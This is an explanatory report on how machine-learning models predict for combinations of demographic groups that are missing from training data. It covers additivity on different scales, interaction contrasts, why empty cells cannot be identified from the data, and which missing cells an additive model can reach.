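# Predicting for unseen intersections of demographic groups: the additive assumption and its limits

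## What it means to predict for a group that was never seen

A machine-learning model that uses gender, age band and ethnic group to make predictions may have training data that include every category of each, but nobody with one particular combination of the three. To predict for a person with that combination, the model has to rely on what it learned about other people and on an assumption about how the characteristics combine. Usually the assumption is that their effects add up, so if being a woman moves the prediction by one amount and being over 80 moves it by another, being a woman over 80 moves it by the sum. Statisticians know the problem as an empty cell in a table. In machine learning it falls under compositional generalisation, the study of whether a system can handle new combinations of familiar parts. It also matters for fairness research, since the missing people tend to belong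 to more than one minority.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell blond hair from any other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs labelled for hair colour and gender. The two hair labels and two genders make four groups. The researchers removed every blond woman from the training photographs, then tested the classifier on all four groups. They used ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the training data. The classifier was right on 87% of the test photographs overall but on only 4% in the group where it did worst. When the training data included all four groups, accuracy in the worst group was 52%.

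The classifier's training data included women and blond men, but blond women had been removed. A female face therefore perfectly predicted non-blond hair in the training data. A rule that labels every woman as non-blond makes no mistakes on women in training but misclassifies every blond woman afterwards.

### The basic terms

An attribute is a recorded characteristic with a fixed set of values, such as gender or age band. An intersection, or cell, is a combination of one value from each attribute, and the people who share it form an intersectional group. The training support is the set of intersections with at least one training example. In the CelebA test, it contains three intersections. An unseen intersection is one outside the training support, but each of its values occurs in training in some other combination.

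The usual way to represent these combinations as numbers is a one-hot code. Each attribute gets a block with one position per value, and the block has a 1 at the person's value and 0 everywhere else. If woman is [1, 0], man is [0, 1], blond is [1, 0] and not blond is [0, 1], then a blond woman has the code [1, 0, 1, 0]. With m attributes of d values each, the code has md positions and exactly m ones. Training data without blond women still has a 1 in every position, because other women have a 1 in the first and fourth positions and blond men have a 1 in the second and third. But no training example has a 1 in both the first and third positions.

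Mahajan and colleagues use the term compositional shift for the change from such training data to a population that includes the missing combinations. In their definition, x is the input (a photograph, say), z is the combination of attribute values, p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in use. The first condition is p(x|z) = q(x|z), which means that inputs from people with a given combination have the same distribution in training and in use. The second is that some combinations found in use are absent from the training distribution, although each individual attribute value is present. The first condition can fail if, for example, a hospital's older women all come from a new clinic with a different scanner. Their images then differ for a reason unrelated to age or gender, so a correct account of how age and gender combine will not fix the prediction.

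### Rare, missing and new

Two other situations resemble a missing combination but call for different remedies. The first is a rare combination, for which there is a little data. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) counted chest X-rays by age, sex and race in a large hospital collection and found that the rarest cells each held 47 to 92 training images, from 26 to 48 patients. A developer can give those images more weight, show them to the model more often, or pull a noisy estimate for the group towards what a simpler model predicts.

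None of this works on an empty cell. Ordinary training minimises a sum over groups in which each group's loss is weighted by its share of the training data. A missing group has a share of zero, so multiplying its term by any weight still gives zero. The training objective therefore doesn't depend on how the model treats that group, and two models that treat it in opposite ways can have the same training loss.

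The other situation is an attribute value that never appears in the training data. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), a collection of face photographs with more even numbers across races, started from the US Census Bureau's categories but dropped Native Americans and Hawaiian and Pacific Islanders because there were very few examples of either. A model trained on this data has no input for either category. If someone added one, its weight would not have been changed by training. The category's contribution would therefore be unknown, and no rule for combining contributions can supply it.

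Some systems can handle new attribute values, but they use knowledge from other sources. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how people of different backgrounds will rate offensive text. The experimenters held out one value of each attribute, such as Brazil for country and 50 and over for age. Overall, the model did about as well on the held-out groups as on the familiar ones, though its probabilities were less well calibrated. This is probably because the model receives "Brazil" as a word, and that word had already appeared many times in its earlier training.

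The training data contain every attribute value the group has only when the values are familiar and just their combination is missing. Whether those data are enough to predict for the group then depends on how the attributes combine, which is the subject of this report. The distinction between these situations depends on how finely the analyst divides the attributes, since merging two age bands can make an empty cell disappear. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, note that analysts often fold small groups into a catch-all category such as "other", or leave them out. This removes the gap from the table, but the table then no longer shows how the system treats those people.

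### Three things one might want to know

A hospital example from Herlihy and colleagues helps to separate three quantities. An AI system scores diabetes patients on their risk of readmission within 30 days, and the hospital refers everyone who scores above a threshold to a care programme. Suppose, with invented figures, that the readmission rate is 10% among younger men, 14% among younger women and 20% among older men, and that the training data contain no older women.

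The simplest target is the average outcome of the missing group, here the readmission rate among older women. It is a single number, and estimating it takes an assumption about how group averages combine. If the effects of age and gender add up in percentage points, the answer is 10 + 4 + 10 = 24%. (Whether percentage points are the right units is a question of its own.)

A doctor with one older woman in front of her wants a prediction for that patient given her history and test results, which the average does not provide. This prediction requires an assumption about how the patients' records, and not just their outcomes, depend on the attributes. One could assume that a given blood result means the same for an older woman as for everyone else. Mahajan and colleagues assume instead that each attribute contributes separately to how likely a given input is. Either assumption can be wrong even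 if the 24% is exactly right.

An auditor wants the model's error rate on the group, and Herlihy and colleagues define several versions. Accuracy is the probability that the prediction matches the outcome, the selection rate is the probability that a score reaches the threshold, and the false negative rate is the probability that a patient who is readmitted scored below it. All of these depend on both the model and the outcomes, so the assumption must be about how the model's mistakes combine across attributes. Additive outcomes do not imply additive mistakes. A model might give every older woman a score of 24% in a hospital with a threshold of 30%. If 24% of older women are readmitted, its average prediction is exactly right. But no older woman is referred, so the false negative rate is 100%, while accuracy is 76% because the other 76% are not readmitted.

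The standard way to measure a group's error rate is to compute it on the group's evaluation records. The variance of that estimate is typically inversely proportional to the number of records, and with no records there is no estimate. In the diabetes data, 5,000 patients include 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and 6 Hispanic women over 80. If none of the six was readmitted, the group has an accuracy but its false negative rate is undefined, because that rate is computed only on readmitted patients. A group absent from training can still be present in the evaluation data, as the blond women were in the CelebA test, and then anyone can measure its error directly. The problem is harder when a group is absent from both, because no direct measurement is possible.

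### Why cells run empty

With m attributes of d values each, there are md single values but d^m cells, or combinations of values. Three attributes with five values each have 15 values and 125 cells, while ten such attributes have 50 values and 9,765,625 cells. A data set of ordinary size can therefore contain every value many times and still miss nearly all of the combinations.

Even with only three attributes, some groups in FairFace have few images. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, divided its 86,744 training images into 126 groups by seven races, nine age bands and two genders. An even split would put about 688 images in each group, but the actual counts range from 2,972 for white women aged 20 to 29 to 22 for Middle Eastern women over 70. Age accounts for most of the imbalance. The band from 20 to 29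 has 25,598 images, while the band over 70 has 842, and each is divided among 14 groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo, who created FairFace, aimed to balance race and doubted that anyone could balance every combination of attributes in photographs taken outside a laboratory.

So all 126 cells in FairFace contain at least one person, though some groups are rare. Adding a fourth attribute could easily leave some cells empty. If 2% of people in every group have a particular medical condition, for example, a random set of 22 people has a 64% chance of including nobody with it. Ibrahim and colleagues report the same thing in their X-ray data, where the rarest demographic cells often have no images of the less common diseases.

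A group can also be missing from the data by design rather than by chance. The US drug regulator, the FDA (1993), acknowledged when it revised a 1977 policy that the policy had excluded women of childbearing potential from the early studies of most drugs. A larger study under the same policy would still have had no data on that combination of sex and age. Adding artificial data does not automatically fill such gaps. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that when face generators received a neutral prompt with no demographic instructions, an average of only 7 of 24 combinations of age, gender and race appeared in more than negligible numbers.

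### Where the number comes from

A model gives an answer for an empty cell because it is a formula or procedure that accepts any valid code, and ordinary training adds no output for "no data". A classifier's probabilities must also sum to one over the labels it learned. Mahajan and colleagues point out that if the labels are the groups themselves, ERM gives the missing group a probability of zero and divides the total among the others. In other cases, the prediction depends on the type of model, as the invented readmission rates illustrate.

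A linear model makes the additive assumption automatically, because it has one weight for each position in the one-hot code and adds up the weights that apply. It learns the weight for age from data on older men and the weight for gender from data on younger women, so it predicts 24% for older women.

A decision tree splits the training data by one attribute at a time and predicts the average of the final branch a person falls into. With equal numbers in the three known groups, the usual splitting criterion would divide by age first, because that leaves the least variation within the branches. The older branch then contains only men, so the tree cannot split it by gender and predicts the older men's 20% for an older woman. If the tree had split by gender first, it would have predicted the younger women's 14% for her.

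When an attribute has many values, as ethnic group does, one of them can be present in the training data but absent from a particular branch of a decision tree, such as the branch for women over 80, because of the splits above it. If the tree then splits that branch by ethnic group, the data don't determine which way a member of the absent group should go, so the prediction depends on a convention chosen by the software's programmers. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (Au, 2017) examined this problem in two widely used programs. For numerical predictions, both programs filled in an average of zero for the absent value. When all the outcomes are positive, as medical costs are, zero is below every real average, so the absent group always goes to the side with the lower predictions. In some yes-or-no problems, the result could depend on the order in which the user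 had listed the two answers. Other software stops at the split and uses the average there, or picks a side at random.

Neural networks have no such explicit rule, but they tend to add the effects of separate attributes. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which are simpler models that approximate some neural networks and allow exact proofs. With two attributes, such a model fits the training data with three terms, one for each attribute and one for the specific pair. An unseen pair has no term of its own, so the prediction is the sum of the two attribute terms. That sum is usually too small, because the pair terms absorbed part of the effect during training. In one setting they work through, their formula gives predictions two-thirds the size they should be. For older women, this would mean a figure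 somewhere below 24%. The image networks they trained showed the same compression. In the theory, an extremely deep network behaves almost like a look-up table, which gives no useful prediction for a new combination.

Even a plain table of counts needs a rule for estimating rates in groups with no records. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a common one, a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases of each outcome to every group. If it adds equal numbers of each, the estimated readmission rate for an empty group is 50%, because the group has only imaginary cases, whatever the rates in other groups.

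The same three known rates have now produced 24%, 20%, 14% and 50%, and the training data cannot show which is closest. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an intersection was missing from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) disputes the common view that networks are confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. It finds that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess one could make without looking at the input. But a photograph of a blond woman is not far from photographs of other women and of blond men, so a network's prediction for it may not drift towards that constant.

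## The additive assumption, and why it depends on the scale

The linear model in the readmission example predicted 24% for older women by adding the effect of being a woman to the effect of being older. For any number of attributes, the assumption behind that sum is:

cell mean = baseline + one term for each attribute value the group has

The cell mean is the group's average outcome, such as its readmission rate. The term for "woman" is the same number for women of every age and ethnic group. Analysts usually choose one value of each attribute as the reference and set its term to zero, so the baseline is the mean of the group that has all the reference values. For the seven races, nine age bands and two genders in FairFace, the model has a baseline and 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 terms to estimate, so 16 numbers determine the means of all 126 groups.

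Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, used an additive model to audit how language models judge people. They generated 10,000 imaginary Indians who differed in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion, and had each language model answer questionnaire items about each person. They then fitted one term per attribute value, and counted an interaction wherever a group's average answers differed from the sum of its terms by more than chance would explain.

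### The rule for a missing fourth cell

With two binary attributes, the model gives a simple rule. Call the baseline b, the effect of being a woman w and the effect of being older a. Younger men then have a mean of b, younger women b + w, older men b + a, and older women b + w + a. Adding the means of younger women and older men counts the baseline twice, so subtracting the mean of younger men gives the answer:

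(b + w) + (b + a) − b = b + w + a

In the readmission example this is 14 + 20 − 10 = 24%. The rule adds the two groups that share one attribute value with the missing group and subtracts the group that shares neither. The prediction is the same whichever group the analyst picks as the baseline. Equivalently, the rule applies the gap of 4 percentage points between younger women and younger men to older patients.

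When the fourth cell does have data, anyone can check the rule. In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol measure the departure as

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

where p11 is the rate with both attributes, p10 and p01 are the rates with one of them, and p00 is the rate with neither. This is the interaction contrast. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, give an example with a baseline risk of 4% and risks of 8% and 12% for people with one risk factor, so the additive prediction for people with both is 16%. If their actual risk is 20%, the contrast is +4 percentage points, and if it is 13%, the contrast is −3. For a missing group, the interaction contrast is exactly the error of the additive prediction.

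An additive model fitted to all four cells can make this error look smaller than it is. Suppose older women have a readmission rate of 28%, so the contrast is 4 points. With equal numbers in each group, least squares spreads the discrepancy over the four cells, so each prediction is off by only 1 point. An additive model fitted only to the other three cells is off by the full 4 points for older women.

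A contrast of zero does not mean that the group fares well. Older women have the highest readmission rate of the four groups, 24%, even though there is no interaction. A zero contrast also doesn't settle any question about intersectionality, a theory from Black feminist scholarship about how systems such as racism and sexism interlock. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) point out that people can face discrimination specific to their intersection without a detectable interaction in a particular outcome. In their view, failing to find an interaction neither proves nor disproves such discrimination.

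### What "affine" means, and what it permits

Mahajan and colleagues write the rule for the missing cell in one-hot codes. In the CelebA example, the code for a blond woman is the code for a non-blond woman, plus the code for a blond man, minus the code for a non-blond man:

[1, 0, 1, 0] = [1, 0, 0, 1] + [0, 1, 1, 0] − [0, 1, 0, 1]

The weights are +1, +1 and −1. They add up to one, which makes the prediction an affine combination of the three rates. The weights must add up to one because every group's mean contains the baseline exactly once. An ordinary weighted average also meets this condition, but its weights are never negative, so it always lies between the smallest and largest values. The negative weight allows a prediction of 24% from rates of 10%, 14% and 20%. In larger tables, the additive model can predict exactly those missing cells whose means it can express as affine combinations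 of the observed means.

People also describe the model as linear in group membership, which sounds more restrictive than it is. The restriction applies only to how the group codes enter the formula. A prediction for a patient with medical record x could take the form

f(x) + g(x, gender) + h(x, age band)

where f, g and h are any functions at all, including neural networks. A high blood sugar reading could raise the risk steeply in older patients and hardly at all in younger ones, and the curve could have a different shape again for women. The formula only rules out an extra adjustment specific to older women. The rule for the missing cell then applies separately to each record: take the prediction for a younger woman with that record, add the one for an older man with the same record, and subtract the one for a younger man.

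Mahajan and colleagues allow the same freedom. Their additive energy distribution has one term per attribute, and each term can be any function of the input as long as the resulting probabilities can sum to one. The model is additive in the negative logarithm of the input's probability density, not in the outcome. Even if a formula for the outcome is additive for every individual record, the group averages may not be additive, because the mix of records may differ from group to group.

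### Why the data cannot supply the missing interaction

One might hope to avoid the assumption by letting the training data determine the interaction. For two binary attributes, the model with an interaction is

rate = α0 + α1·woman + α2·older + α3·woman·older

where "woman" and "older" are each 1 or 0, and α3 equals the interaction contrast. The product woman·older is 1 only for older women. If the training data contain none, α3 is multiplied by zero in every record, and the model fits equally well whatever its value.

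Each prediction in the previous section amounts to a different choice of α3. The linear model's 24% corresponds to an α3 of zero, the two decision trees' 20% and 14% correspond to −4 and −10 points, and the 50% from imaginary cases corresponds to +26 points. The only limit on α3 is that the rate must lie between 0 and 100%, so α3 can be anything from −24 to +76 points.

Statistical software shows this problem if the analyst includes the interaction in the model. In *two-factor linear models with missing cells*, a discussion on the mailing list of the programming language R, a respondent explains that when one cell has no data, R's regression function reports one interaction coefficient as missing, while the fitted values still equal the means of the cells with data. Purdue University's *Ch12. Analysis of Variance*, lecture notes on unbalanced tables, states more generally that with m empty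 cells, an analyst can estimate every cell mean only by imposing m independent conditions on the empty ones. For a single empty cell, the condition could set the interaction contrast to zero or to another value, such as 7.

Collecting more data on the groups already present would not help. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes between statistical problems, which come from too small a sample, and identification problems, which would remain with a sample of unlimited size. An empty cell is an identification problem, because the outcomes of people whom nobody sampled do not affect the distribution of the sampled data. Assuming that similar people have similar outcomes is not enough either, because it doesn't specify how similar is similar enough. Extrapolation requires an assumption about the shape of the whole relationship, such as additivity. A test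 can reveal that such an assumption fails where there are data, but failure elsewhere, Manski writes, is "inherently not detectable".

The usual margin of error does not cover this risk either. With a million patients in each of the three known groups, the linear model would predict 24% for older women, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 percentage points either side, but the true rate could still be 14% or 50%. King and Zeng explain in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) that a confidence interval is accurate only if the model is right, and that researchers can verify a model's form only in or near their data. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) makes the same point about medical studies that lack some kinds of patient. An analyst who extrapolates to those patients must separately assume that the outcome model is also correct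 for them.

So the analyst brings the additive assumption to the data. Other evidence can make it more or less plausible. For instance, *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that the answers of real intersectional groups in US surveys were close to additive. But evidence from populated cells cannot test the assumption in an empty cell.

### Adding on different scales

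Even someone who is confident that effects add up has to choose the scale on which they add. Suppose a lender approves loans for 60% of younger men, 40% of younger women and 30% of older men, and has never had an application from an older woman.

If probabilities add, being a woman costs 20 percentage points, and the prediction for older women is 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0.10.

If the logarithms of probabilities add, the probabilities multiply. Women's approval rate is two-thirds of men's among the young, and two-thirds of 0.30 is 0.20.

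The remaining common choice is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The odds of approval are 1.5 for younger men, 0.667 for younger women and 0.429 for older men. If the effects of age and gender add on the log-odds scale, the odds for older women are 0.667 × 0.429 / 1.5 = 0.190, or a probability of 0.16.

The same three rates therefore give a predicted approval rate for older women of one in ten or one in five, depending on the scale. The table shows these predictions and those for three other sets of invented rates, the last of which is the readmission example.

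| Baseline | One attribute | Other attribute | Prediction if probabilities add | If logarithms add | If log-odds add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Some of these predictions are impossible. With rates of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20, adding the effects in probabilities gives the missing group an approval rate of −0.10, so the effects cannot be additive on that scale. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) gives a medical example in which two drugs each cut a risk by 75%, and the sum implies a negative risk for people who take both. The paper recommends treating "not taking the drug" as the risk factor instead. But this makes the people on both drugs the reference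 group, which doesn't help if they are the missing group. Adding effects in logarithms avoids negative rates but can give rates above 100%. Adding them in log-odds always gives a rate between 0 and 100%, though that rate can still be wrong.

Developers often choose a scale without noticing, because it comes with the model. A linear regression adds in probabilities and a logistic regression adds in log-odds, so switching from one to the other changes the prediction for older women's readmissions from 24% to 27%. Rahul and colleagues found that the way an outcome is recorded can matter too, because rounding answers to the steps of a questionnaire scale creates interactions by itself. For example, averages of 2.0, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.6 are additive, but they round to 2, 2, 2 and 3, which are not.

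### Additive on one scale, interacting on another

The scales can't usually all be right, and for probabilities and their logarithms a little algebra shows why. If probabilities add, then p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. If logarithms add, then p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Substituting the expression for p11 into the other equation and rearranging gives

(p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) = 0

One of the two brackets must be zero, so one of the attributes has no effect in the baseline group. If both have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting in itself, since it only shows that both attributes have an effect.

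Other pairs of scales allow exceptions, but only by coincidence. For example, rates of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 are additive in both probabilities and log-odds because they are symmetric around one half.

An interaction that disappears on another scale is called removable. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates one with 1,000 simulated records in which two variables have additive effects on the logarithm of the outcome. The interaction is significant in a regression on the outcome itself but not in a regression on its logarithm.

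Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, note that no change of scale can remove an interaction in which an effect reverses direction, such as a treatment that helps men on average and harms women. For the same reason, if younger women have a higher readmission rate than younger men, additivity on any scale that keeps rates in order predicts a higher rate for older women than for older men. The prediction for older women is above 20%, and the scale affects only how far above. If the gap reverses with age, all of these predictions are wrong.

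### The argument over which scale to use

Epidemiologists have argued about the choice of scale for decades, often using smoking and asbestos as the example. In one data set that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.50% for both. If the group exposed to both had been missing, adding the two increases in risk would have predicted 1.51% for it, and multiplying the risk ratios would have predicted 5.79%. The actual risk falls between the two predictions, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale.

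Berrington de González and Cox discuss another study of the same two exposures, in which the multiplicative prediction did far worse. Compared with people exposed to neither, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked and 10.2 times as high for people exposed only to asbestos. For people with both exposures, the additive prediction was 30.9 times, the multiplicative prediction was 221.3 times, and the observed risk was 43.1 times as high. Someone who chose the multiplicative assumption based on the first data set would have overestimated the combined risk in the second about fivefold.

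The usual argument for the additive scale is that it measures how many people are affected. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The drug multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no multiplicative interaction. But 100 doses would cure three extra people with the first genotype and six with the second, so a health service with only 100 doses would cure more people by giving them to the second group.

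Some epidemiologists also argue that the additive scale is closer to biology. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) detects an interaction in a standard teaching example with a model that adds probabilities, but not with models that add logarithms or log-odds. It takes this as support for assessing biological interaction by departures from additivity. The explanatory paper for the reporting guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* is more cautious, and states that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

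The case for multiplicative scales rests partly on convenience. Logistic regression rarely fails to converge, and standard software reports its interaction term automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed whether effects varied between groups, but only one study reported an additive measure. Ratios also seem to vary less from one population to another. In a comparison of 125 meta-analyses, effects differed significantly between studies in 47% of them when measured as differences in risk, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol are unsure how much of this gap is real, since the tests may be less able to detect variation in ratios.

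They advise reporting both scales. That works well for describing four known rates, but an analyst filling an empty cell needs the scale on which the effects actually add up. The public health argument doesn't help identify that scale, since a health service can care about numbers of people even if risks multiply. The evidence that ratios vary less is more relevant, but it concerns medical treatments and may not apply to attributes such as gender and ethnic group. Berrington de González and Cox write that biological or other information to favour one scale is rarely available. An analyst can at least calculate the prediction on each plausible scale and report the range, which is 24 to 28% for readmissions and 10 to 20% for loans. The range shows how much the choice of scale matters, but the true rate could fall outside it if none of those scales is right.

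### Three attributes and a weaker assumption

With three binary attributes there are eight cells. If seven have data, the analyst can drop the assumption that every pair of attributes combines additively, and assume only that the interaction between two of them is the same at both values of the third. Statisticians describe this as a three-way interaction of zero. Writing p110 for the rate among people with the first two attributes but not the third, and so on, the assumption is

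p111 − p101 − p011 + p001 = p110 − p100 − p010 + p000

The left side is the interaction contrast of the first two attributes among people who have the third, and the right side is the same contrast among people who don't. Rearranging gives the missing cell:

p111 = p110 + p101 + p011 − p100 − p010 − p001 + p000

The formula adds the groups with exactly two of the attributes, subtracts the groups with exactly one, and adds the group with none. The weights again sum to one, so the prediction is an affine combination of the known cells. Katsoulis and colleagues extend this pattern of alternating signs to any number of attributes.

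Suppose the hospital also records whether patients live alone, and has data on every group except older women who live alone. Among patients who live with others, the invented readmission rates are 10% for younger men, 14% for younger women, 20% for older men and 27% for older women. Among those who live alone, they are 12% for younger men, 17% for younger women and 25% for older men. For the missing group, the formula gives 27 + 17 + 25 − 14 − 20 − 12 + 10 = 33%. Adding the three separate effects to the baseline would give 10 + 4 + 10 + 2 = 26%. The difference of 7 points is the sum of the three pairwise interactions, which the hospital can now measure instead of assuming they are zero.

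The choice of scale still matters, since the same calculation with logarithms gives 34%. The weaker assumption also requires much more data. With ten binary attributes, the additive model requires as few as 11 suitably chosen cells, while assuming only that the ten-way interaction is zero requires all 1,023 cells other than the one being predicted. The prediction is also noisier. If the seven known cells in the hospital example have equally precise rates, the variance of the 33% prediction is seven times that of a single cell's rate, because the errors of all seven accumulate. An additive model fitted to the same seven cells would give a prediction with the same variance as a single cell's rate.

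A weaker assumption can also lead to a worse prediction. Katsoulis and colleagues studied deaths among 15,903 Greek women by whether they were obese, whether they smoked and whether their diet was far from the Mediterranean one. In their fitted model, women with all three risk factors died at about 3.5 times the rate of women with none. If that group had been missing from the data, adding the three separate effects would have predicted 2.3 times the rate, and assuming only that the three-way interaction was zero would have predicted 1.5 times. The second prediction was lower because each pair of risk factors had a combined effect smaller than the sum of its parts, and it assumed those shortfalls also applied to women with all three, for whom the combined effect was in fact larger than the sum. The three-way interaction is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from zero to twice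 the estimate.

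## Which missing intersections can be reached

The rule for a missing fourth cell requires data on the other three. In a larger table, some of those may be missing too, and then the additive assumption determines the predictions for some empty cells but not for others. A prediction can be undetermined even when every attribute value appears somewhere in the training data. Suppose that all the women in a data set come from a maternity hospital and all the men from a veterans' hospital. An additive model cannot separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of being treated at the maternity hospital, so it has no definite prediction for a woman at the veterans' hospital.

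A missing cell is reachable if all additive models that exactly match the means of the seen cells give the same prediction for it. That prediction can still be wrong, because the effects may not be additive. Even if they are, the means of the seen cells don't determine the mean of an unreachable cell.

### The discrete affine hull

Mahajan and colleagues describe the reachable cells using one-hot codes. If the training data contain the cells s1, s2, …, sk, a cell z is reachable when there are weights α1, …, αk such that

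code(z) = α1·code(s1) + α2·code(s2) + … + αk·code(sk), with α1 + α2 + … + αk = 1

The set of all such cells is called the discrete affine hull of the training data. It is discrete because it includes only actual combinations of groups. A code halfway between "woman" and "man" satisfies the formula but is excluded because it doesn't correspond to any cell.

The rule for a missing fourth cell is the simplest case. The code for older women equals the code for older men, minus the code for younger men, plus the code for younger women. Listed in this order, each group shares one value with the next, and the weights alternate between +1 and −1. Longer combinations follow the same pattern.

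The proof that the data reach every cell in the hull takes only a few lines. An additive model f adds up one number for each 1 in the code (the baseline can be part of the numbers for one attribute), so its prediction is linear in the code. If code(z) is the weighted sum above, then

f(z) = α1·f(s1) + α2·f(s2) + … + αk·f(sk)

The right-hand side contains only the means of seen cells, so two additive models that agree on those means must also agree on z. The argument works on any scale on which the effects are additive.

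Mahajan and colleagues prove a similar result for their additive energy distributions, in which the log-density of the input is additive. If a fitted model of this kind has the correct density for every seen group, it also has the correct density for every group in the hull. In their example, the inputs are points in a plane and each group forms a round Gaussian cloud, with training clouds centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the densities of the clouds at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), dividing by the density of the cloud at (1, 1) and rescaling gives the missing group, a cloud centred at (−1, −1). No mixture of the three training clouds is centred there. The classifier in the next section relies on this result.

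### A test for two attributes

With two attributes, one can find the reachable cells by drawing the table. Two seen cells are linked if they share a value, meaning they are in the same row or column. These links divide the seen cells into connected components, in which a chain of links joins every pair of cells. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a cell is reachable if and only if its row and its column both contain seen cells from the same component.

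Take three ethnic groups, A, B and C, and three age bands. The training data contain young and middle-aged members of A, young members of B and old members of C, with these invented readmission rates:

| | Young | Middle | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% | missing |
| B | 16% | missing | missing |
| C | missing | missing | 30% |

The three cells in rows A and B are linked. Their rows and columns cross in four places, so we can predict the one missing cell among them, middle-aged members of B, as 14 + 16 − 10 = 20%. The cell for old members of C has no links, since nobody else in the data is old or belongs to C. We therefore can't predict the other four of the five missing cells, even though every group and every age band is in the data.

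Now suppose that the hospital collects records for old members of A and finds a readmission rate of 22%. The new cell shares a row with the other cells for A and a column with old members of C, so it joins the two components. Together they cover every row and column, so the data now reach all nine cells. For example, the predicted rate for middle-aged members of C is the rate for old members of C, minus the rate for old members of A, plus the rate for middle-aged members of A, which gives 30 − 22 + 14 = 22%.

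This works because the effects cancel along the path. Writing each cell as the sum of its two values,

(C + old) − (A + old) + (A + middle) = C + middle

In a longer chain, the signs keep alternating. Each intermediate row or column effect appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these effects cancel and only those of the missing cell's row and column remain. If the chain runs through several cells in the same row or column, the calculation skips the ones in between.

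### Why the data cannot reach the other cells

Before the hospital collected the extra records, the cell for old members of C was the only one that included either old people or members of C. Its rate of 30% is 20 points above the rate for young members of A, so the effects of C and of old age must add up to 20 points. A model in which C adds 5 points and old age adds 15 predicts a rate of 25% for old members of A. A model with those two effects swapped predicts 15%, and both models fit all four seen cells perfectly.

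The same argument works for any missing cell whose row and column belong to different components. Given any additive model that fits the data, we can add a number t to the effect of every row in the component that contains the missing cell's row, and subtract t from the effect of every column in that component. Predictions for the seen cells in that component stay the same, because each gains t from its row and loses t from its column. The other components are unaffected. But the prediction for the missing cell rises by t, because its column is in a different component and its effect hasn't changed. Since t can be any number, the prediction for the missing cell can be too.

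Mahajan and colleagues use this shift to prove that the limit also applies to additive energy distributions with two attributes. In these distributions, t can vary with the input. They choose it so that the missing group's two energy terms cancel, which makes the model's density for that group flat. The model still fits every seen group exactly, but it is wrong about the missing group unless the true density is also flat. The theorem proves only that such wrong models exist, so training could still produce a model that gets an unreachable group right, but its fit to the training data would not be evidence that it had.

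Software will still produce a number for an unreachable cell. In the example with four seen cells, a regression program that drops redundant terms would set either the effect of C or the effect of old age to zero, often depending on which attribute the analyst listed first. The prediction for old members of A would then be 30% or 10%. A program with a small penalty on large effects would split the 20 points equally between the two effects and predict 20%.

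The test also shows which data would help most. The number of unknowns is one less than the number of components, and each new cell that joins two components removes one unknown. In the example, records for any of the four unreachable cells would have made the other three reachable. Records for middle-aged members of B would not have helped, because that cell was already reachable.

### More than two attributes

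Linking cells that share a value doesn't work as a test when there are three or more attributes. Suppose a hospital records whether patients are women, are older and live alone, and has data on four of the eight groups: younger men who live with others, older women who live with others, younger women who live alone, and older men who live alone. Any two of these groups differ in two attributes, but their codes can still be combined to produce the codes for all eight groups. The prediction for older women who live alone is half the sum of the rates for the three groups with two of the characteristics, minus half the rate for the group with none.

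If the hospital had no data on younger men who live with others, it could not use the additive model to predict the rate for any of the five missing groups. The remaining three groups would still include every attribute value, and each pair of groups would still share one value, but an additive model with three binary attributes has four unknown numbers, and three rates cannot determine them all.

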